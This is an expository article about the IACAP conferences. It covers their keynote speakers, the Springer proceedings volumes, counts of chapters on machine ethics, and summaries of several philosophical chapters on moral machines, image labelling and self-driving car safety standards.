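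In a project running from 2025 to 2030, Sullivan aims to develop a theory of how to judge such simplifications and how they can fail. For example, a program that predicts crime from arrest records treats arrests as if they were crimes. This may be harmless when working out how many cells a police station needs, but it is a much worse basis for keeping a particular person in prison. Such a theory seems all the more desirable for large learned models because nobody chooses their simplifications one by one, whereas Schelling knew what his model left out.

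Sterkenburg's current research is on inductive bias, which IACAP defines as "the assumptions that allow a learning algorithm to learn". Suppose a program has to learn which mushrooms are poisonous from three yes-or-no features. There are 2³ = 8 kinds of mushroom and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules about which kinds are poisonous. Once the program has data on five kinds, eight rules still fit. For each of the three remaining kinds, four of those rules classify it as poisonous and four as safe. The data alone do not favour either answer, so the program needs a further assumption, such as that simple rules are more likely to be true.

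One proposal measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Sterkenburg's doctoral thesis critically examined whether this could support a universal method of prediction. A standard difficulty is that the length depends on the programming language, so choosing a language introduces an inductive bias. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant c such that |K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c for all data x. This difference can determine what counts as simple when x is short, though it hardly matters when x is very long.

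Sterkenburg has also worked on a version of PAC learning, the standard mathematical theory of how many examples a learner needs to be probably nearly right. In this version, the learner must be a procedure a computer could run. The work solved an open problem from a conference on learning theory. LMU Munich's *Tom Sterkenburg Receives the 2026 Herbert A. Simon Award* (2026) says the prize was awarded for work on the foundations of machine learning, statistics and scientific reasoning, and does not mention ethics.

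### Award addresses and other keynotes

IACAP's board picks the award winners, but a partner society or the local organisers are more likely to choose the other keynote speakers. The table lists the two groups separately for seven meetings.

| Year | Award addresses | Other keynotes |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Bringsjord, Piccinini | Judith Simon, Hector Zenil, Gregory Chaitin |
| 2016 | Copeland, Miłkowski | Mario Piazza, Floridi |
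| 2018 | none (both winners absent) | Ned Block, Zalta (announced) |
| 2019 | Weckert, Durán | Alexandru Baltag |
| 2021 | Nissenbaum, Véliz | Sabina Leonelli, Linnet Taylor, Rafael Capurro |
| 2023 | Shagrir, Creel | Mark Coeckelbergh |
| 2025 | Müller, Sullivan | Philip Brey |

IACAP (2014) listed five titles for Thessaloniki, none of them about ethics. Chaitin, a founder of the theory behind Kolmogorov complexity, spoke on "Conceptual Complexity and Algorithmic Information", and Zenil on computation in synthetic biology. Judith Simon spoke on how technology and social life together shape knowledge. Bringsjord attacked the dominance of Bayesianism, the view that rational belief is a matter of updating probabilities, and Piccinini spoke on computation and the metaphysics of mind.

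At Ferrara two years later, nine of the 40 contributed papers were about the ethics or autonomy of machines, but none of the four keynotes was. According to the abstracts in IACAP's *2016 Annual Meeting* (2016), Floridi argued that the law should base privacy directly on human dignity, rather than on property or free expression. Piazza discussed the economist Kenneth Arrow's paradox that a buyer cannot tell what information is worth without knowing it, but no longer needs to pay once the seller reveals it. Piazza compared this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else.

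The two award addresses at Ferrara were even further from ethics. Copeland argued that the idea of storing a program in a computer's memory was several ideas, which emerged over about ten years. This could settle some disputes about who invented it, because historians may have been arguing about different ideas. Miłkowski asked how to combine separate models of mental tasks into a model of a whole mind, and compared three ways: a shared architecture, software links between models, and common limits such as the size of working memory.

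IACAP announced Block, Zalta, King and Johnson as keynote speakers for its 2018 meeting in Warsaw, but the announcement is not a reliable record of who spoke. King later cancelled for personal reasons and Johnson had a scheduling conflict. Both were ethicists who had won that year's awards, and Powers was due to accept the awards for them. That left Block, a philosopher of mind, and Zalta, a metaphysician, on the list. Block was probably invited partly because Miłkowski, who organised the meeting, was also co-organising a conference on consciousness in Kraków the following week.

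Baltag, who co-organised the special track on logic, gave a keynote on surprise at the 2019 conference in Mexico City. Abel (2019) describes the talk in detail in *IACAP 2019 Notes*. In the puzzle Baltag discussed, a teacher says there will be an exam next week and that the students will not know the day even the evening before. A student reasons that the exam cannot be on Friday, because by Thursday evening everyone would know. Thursday is then the last possible day, so the same argument rules it out, and so on back to Monday. The student concludes that there can be no surprise exam, and is then surprised by one.

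Baltag treated each piece of evidence as the set of possibilities it leaves open. If A is the set of days still possible, a student can know that the exam is on day x exactly when some piece of evidence U leaves only that day (U ∩ A = {x}). If there has been no exam by Thursday evening, only Friday is left, so an exam on Friday cannot be a surprise. Removing every such day from A gives the set d(A). If the teacher means that the exam will surprise even students who use the announcement itself, the set of possible days must satisfy d(A) = A, and for a school week only the empty set does. If the teacher means only that students could not have worked out the day without the announcement, they can rule out only Friday.

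In a Covey address at the same meeting, which was about ethics in a broad sense, Weckert argued that people have a "technology fetish", an excessive and irrational devotion to developing new technology. They want faster computers, for instance, without asking what the present ones lack. Weckert also gave two other reasons why development continues despite people's worries. Its benefits may outweigh its risks, and people may prefer a technical fix to changing how they live. If the benefits do outweigh the risks, the devotion is rational, so the charge of a fetish depends on showing that this explanation is incomplete. Durán's Simon address compared two accounts of computer simulations, one treating them as techniques for solving problems and the other as descriptions of patterns of behaviour.

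AI was the guiding theme in 2021, but none of the five keynote titles listed on the University of Hamburg's *Keynotes* (2021) mentions it. Nissenbaum spoke on contextual integrity, the theory that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits its context. For example, a patient's diagnosis may go to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Véliz (2021), in *Keynote on July 9, 2021*, argued that nobody should buy or sell personal data, because the loss of privacy takes power away from citizens and so weakens democracy. Leonelli spoke on data science in the pandemic and Taylor on responsibility in computing. Capurro spoke on Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who built an early chatbot and became a critic of AI. Capurro had won an award from INSEIT, IACAP's partner in 2021.

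At Prague in 2023, IACAP listed Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology who has written widely on AI and robot ethics, as the "Invited Keynote" alongside the two award winners. At Enschede in 2025, AISB chose Brey, a philosopher of technology at the host university, Twente, for its own keynote. In both years, the speaker without an IACAP award was the most closely associated with the ethics of technology.

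## What the published volumes contain

Springer has published four books of papers from the annual conferences. In the first three, between 11% and 27% of the chapters are about the ethics of AI, robots or autonomous systems. The contents of the fourth are less certain.

The first book was *Computing and Philosophy* (Müller 2015), from the Thessaloniki meeting. *Philosophy and Computing* (Powers 2017) collects papers from the joint meeting with CEPE. *On the Cognitive, Ethical, and Scientific Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence* (Berkich and d'Alfonso 2019) collects papers from the Ferrara meeting, and *Philosophy of Computing* (Lundgren and Nuñez Hernández 2022) collects papers from the Mexico City meeting.

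| Meeting | Editors | Series and number | First published | Delay | Chapters | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Müller | Synthese Library 375 | December 2015 | 17 months | 18 | 4 |
| 2015 | Powers | Philosophical Studies Series 128 | October 2017 | 28 months | 12 | none |
| 2016 | Berkich and d'Alfonso | Philosophical Studies Series 134 | January 2019 | 31 months | 22 | 6 |
| 2019 | Lundgren and Nuñez Hernández | Philosophical Studies Series 143 | May 2022 | 35 months | 9 | uncertain |

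The figures for 2015 and 2016 include an introduction. Müller's book has a 2016 copyright date, so libraries usually give that year.

Springer's descriptions do not always match the books. The blurb for the 2014 volume lists five themes, ending with "ethics of computation", but the book has only four parts, and its chapters on ethics are in the part on computing and society.

The contents page of the volume for 2016 lists 22 chapters, while the introduction gives the number of contributions as 21 and the blurb gives it as 23. The first two figures agree if one leaves out the introduction itself. The introduction also discusses a paper by Vincenzo Fano and others, on when a physical system carries out a computation, which is missing from the contents page. If the authors or editors withdrew it late, the blurb's 23 is probably the total from before the withdrawal.

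Sources disagree about what the 2019 volume contains. Springer counts nine papers, while a bookseller and a library catalogue list 42 titles. With 42 chapters, the 252-page book would average six pages per chapter, which is very short for philosophy. The longer list also includes three of the keynotes and the special track on logic, so it looks more like a conference programme sent to the publisher early.

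### Counting the chapters

As with the Ferrara programme, the count includes only titles that point to the ethics, responsibility or autonomy of artificial agents. It excludes introductions. The last row uses the list of 42 titles and its group headings, so it describes the Mexico City meeting better than it describes the book.

| Volume | Chapters counted | Ethics of AI, robots or autonomous systems | Computation, logic, information and mind | Other subjects |
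|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 18 | 2 (11%) | 11 (61%) | 5 |
| 2015 | 11 | 3 (27%) | 3 (27%) | 5 |
| 2016 | 21 | 5 (24%) | 9 (43%) | 7 |
| 2019, early list | 42 | 11 (26%) | 17 (40%) | 14 |

The rise after 2014 is based on very few chapters. Three are counted for 2015, but including Shannon Vallor's "AI and the Automation of Wisdom" is debatable, and without it the share is 18%. The partner that year was also a computer ethics conference, which may explain why two more chapters are about the ethics of personal data and big data.

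The 2016 volume is the only one with "artificial intelligence" in its title, but at most eight of its 21 chapters are mainly about AI or robots. They include Richard Evans's attempt to build Kant's principles into a learning program, which is about the mind rather than ethics. Other chapters deal with set theory, choices in video games and online anonymity. The share of chapters on machine ethics is about the same as in the 2015 volume, which has a more general title.

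### From talk to book

According to Müller, the 2014 conference received 78 submissions and accepted 34 for the main track, five for young researchers and 14 as posters. Authors then had until 15 August to send full papers, and they reviewed one another's papers under their own names. By early November each paper had received at least four reviews.

The book did not have room for all the papers, so nine went to a special issue of the journal *Philosophies*. None of the nine fits the rule. The closest is Daniel Kade's paper on whether it is ethical to put motion-capture actors in immersive virtual environments, which is about people's working conditions. Counting the journal papers with those in the book would lower the 2014 share to two in 27, or 7%.

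Machine ethics made up about the same share of the book as of the papers contributed to the 2016 conference in Ferrara. According to Berkich and d'Alfonso, the book represents 40 papers, four keynotes and eight symposia, but the programme has six symposia. The other two may be the podcast session and the Lightning Rounds. Nine of the contributed papers (22.5%) were on machine ethics, and five of those became chapters, making up 24% of the book.

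The selection did change the kind of machine ethics represented. The book has no chapter on autonomous weapons, which were the subject of both a paper and a three-hour symposium at Ferrara. It also omits Powers and Ganascia's talk on programming duties and Muntean and Howard's on artificial virtue. The editors did not necessarily dislike these subjects. Howard and Muntean already had a similar chapter in the 2015 volume, and Berkich left out a talk of his own. Of the four keynotes, only Mario Piazza's, on the price of information, became a chapter.

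The delay between meeting and publication also grew with each book. The volume from the 2019 meeting appeared almost three years later, about six months before the release of ChatGPT, so it soon looked dated through no fault of its contributors.

### Other proceedings and journal issues

IACAP (2011) published complete proceedings for the first merged conference, in Aarhus, through a small press in Münster. They contain short papers in ten tracks, including one on autonomous robots and another on information and robot ethics. Judging by their titles, 10 of the 90 track papers (11%) fit the rule. Including four doubtful ones, such as Mark Waser's "Wisdom Does Imply Benevolence", would raise the share to 16%.

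Ferrara's share, 22.5%, is higher either way. This is a better comparison than any between the Springer books, because each record covers nearly all the papers at a meeting that IACAP held alone. One of Ferrara's nine qualifying papers counted only because of its abstract, but without that paper the share would still be 20%.

At least one symposium at the 2012 congress in Birmingham published its own proceedings, *The Machine Question: AI, Ethics and Moral Responsibility*, which include Ruffo's *The robot, a stranger to ethics* (2012). A 2014 issue of *Philosophy & Technology* on machine morality, edited by David Gunkel and Joanna Bryson, covers much the same subject and may have grown out of the symposium. One of its papers, Torrance's *Artificial consciousness and artificial ethics* (2014), argues that physics and biology limit what the social world can be like, so changes in attitudes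 to machines cannot by themselves settle whether a machine is conscious.

In its call for the 2017 meeting at Stanford, IACAP said that a selection of papers would appear in a Springer volume, but the book seems never to have come out. The best substitute is the 20-page programme with abstracts. No volume seems to have been published for the meetings of 2013, 2018 and 2021 to 2024 either, though many speakers have probably published their papers elsewhere. The 2025 joint proceedings with AISB cover only some of the symposia.

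The European regional conferences did rather better:

- College Publications brought out *Computing, Philosophy and Cognition*, edited by Lorenzo Magnani and Riccardo Dossena, from Pavia in 2004.
- Cambridge Scholars published *Computation, Information, Cognition*, edited by Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic and Susan Stuart, from Mälardalen in 2005.
- IOS Press published *Current Issues in Computing and Philosophy*, edited by Adam Briggle, Katinka Waelbers and Philip Brey, from Twente in 2007.

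Jordi Vallverdú also edited *Thinking Machines and the Philosophy of Computer Science*, which may have come from the 2009 meeting at his university, the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona. IGI Global's *Great Classroom Reference Addresses Ethics, Philosophy, and Computer Science* advertises the book for teaching.

### What the chapters argue

Paul Bello's chapter "Machine Ethics and Modal Psychology", in the 2014 volume, connects machine ethics with how people think about what could, must or might have happened, as they do whenever they blame someone. If a care robot drops a tray on a patient, the family will ask whether the robot could have acted differently, and a robot with only a list of forbidden actions could not answer. In a companion paper, "Mechanizing modal psychology" (2014), Bello points out that robots are about to enter care homes, disaster relief and law enforcement as well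 as war, so people need to consider how to keep them within human norms.

An earlier article, *On How to Build a Moral Machine*, shows how such work might proceed. It starts with a computer model of mindreading, the ability to work out what others believe and want. It adds psychological distance, or how remote something seems to a person, to explain people's intuitions about who caused what.

A model can predict people's judgements without showing that those judgements are right. If people give less weight to harm to distant strangers, a machine built on an accurate model of them will do the same. But a machine may need to infer what people believe and intend even if its moral rules come from somewhere else. Briggs argues in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* that people can trick a robot that only chooses well among clearly stated options. For example, a robot that refuses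 to help thieves might still carry a stolen laptop to a thief's car if the thief claimed to own the laptop.

In "Artificial Moral Cognition", a chapter in the 2015 volume, Don Howard and Ioan Muntean propose machines that learn moral patterns from data about human behaviour, without programmed moral rules. Their view is a kind of functionalism, in which a moral disposition is whatever plays the right part in producing behaviour, whether in a brain or a machine.

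Anthony Beavers had already raised a difficulty for views like this in the presidential address at Aarhus, which IACAP printed in the proceedings. Philosophers often say that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Beavers argued that it also implies "might not", because it makes sense to praise or blame a machine only if it could have acted badly. But it would be wrong to build such a machine, so engineers would build machines that can only behave well and call them moral anyway. "Moral" would then describe behaviour alone, without requiring a conscience or a sense of responsibility, and people might come to apply the word to themselves in the same sense.

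Beavers left open whether this would end ethics or be an overdue redefinition of it. Howard and Muntean can avoid part of the argument because a machine that learns its dispositions could presumably learn bad ones, and so "might not" do what it ought. That possibility makes the machine a better candidate for praise and blame, although it also makes building it a worse idea.

In the 2016 volume, Anna Wilks expands on the Ferrara talk about robots that share responsibility as members of a group. She draws on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea of joint commitment, under which a group's responsibility need not reduce to that of each member. Wilks argues that a machine on a hospital team need not be a person, just as the doctor need not also be a nurse. At least one member must be fully responsible, but the others need only some intelligence and autonomy.

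As Berkich and d'Alfonso note, Wilks still has to explain how much intelligence and autonomy a robot needs to be a member of the team. This is a serious gap, because a programmable drug pump would meet a low standard, while a high one may require the robot to be nearly a person after all. A hospital could also use the robot's membership to spread the blame more thinly among its staff.

Owen King's chapter in the same book develops the Ferrara talk on image-labelling software, whose labels may be presumptuous about people's intentions. A program might label a man running with a handbag as a thief when he is returning it to its owner. King rejects filtering out such labels afterwards, because the filter would already have to be able to identify presumptuous labels. He proposes restricting the training data instead. But whoever prepares the data must also recognise presumptuous labels, so his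 remedy improves on filtering but does not quite solve the problem.

Björn Lundgren's "Self-driving Cars: An Ethical Overview" is on the early list for the 2019 volume but may not be in the book. A journal article with almost the same title, Hansson, Belin and Lundgren's *Self-Driving Vehicles* (2021), came out a year before the book. The article covers much more than how a car should behave in a crash. Children travelling alone might ignore the seat belts, companies could use route data to show passengers political messages, and rich people might pay for faster journeys. Terrorists could hack a car or use it to deliver a bomb. Most of these problems concern what people do with the cars, so they belong to computer ethics at least as much as to machine ethics.

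In *A new standard for accident simulations for self-driving vehicles*, Lundgren (2024) asks what safety standard self-driving cars should have to meet. An earlier study had compared Waymo's cars with people driving old cars. Lundgren objects that the choice is about future cars, and that people could also drive more safely with technology that already exists but is not yet common. Suppose that over the same distance people in old cars would have 100 crashes, people in cars with the best safety systems 40, and self-driving cars 20. Self-driving cars then prevent 80 crashes by the first comparison but only 20 by the second. The second comparison is the right one if governments can get those systems into ordinary cars; otherwise, the fair comparison lies somewhere between the two.
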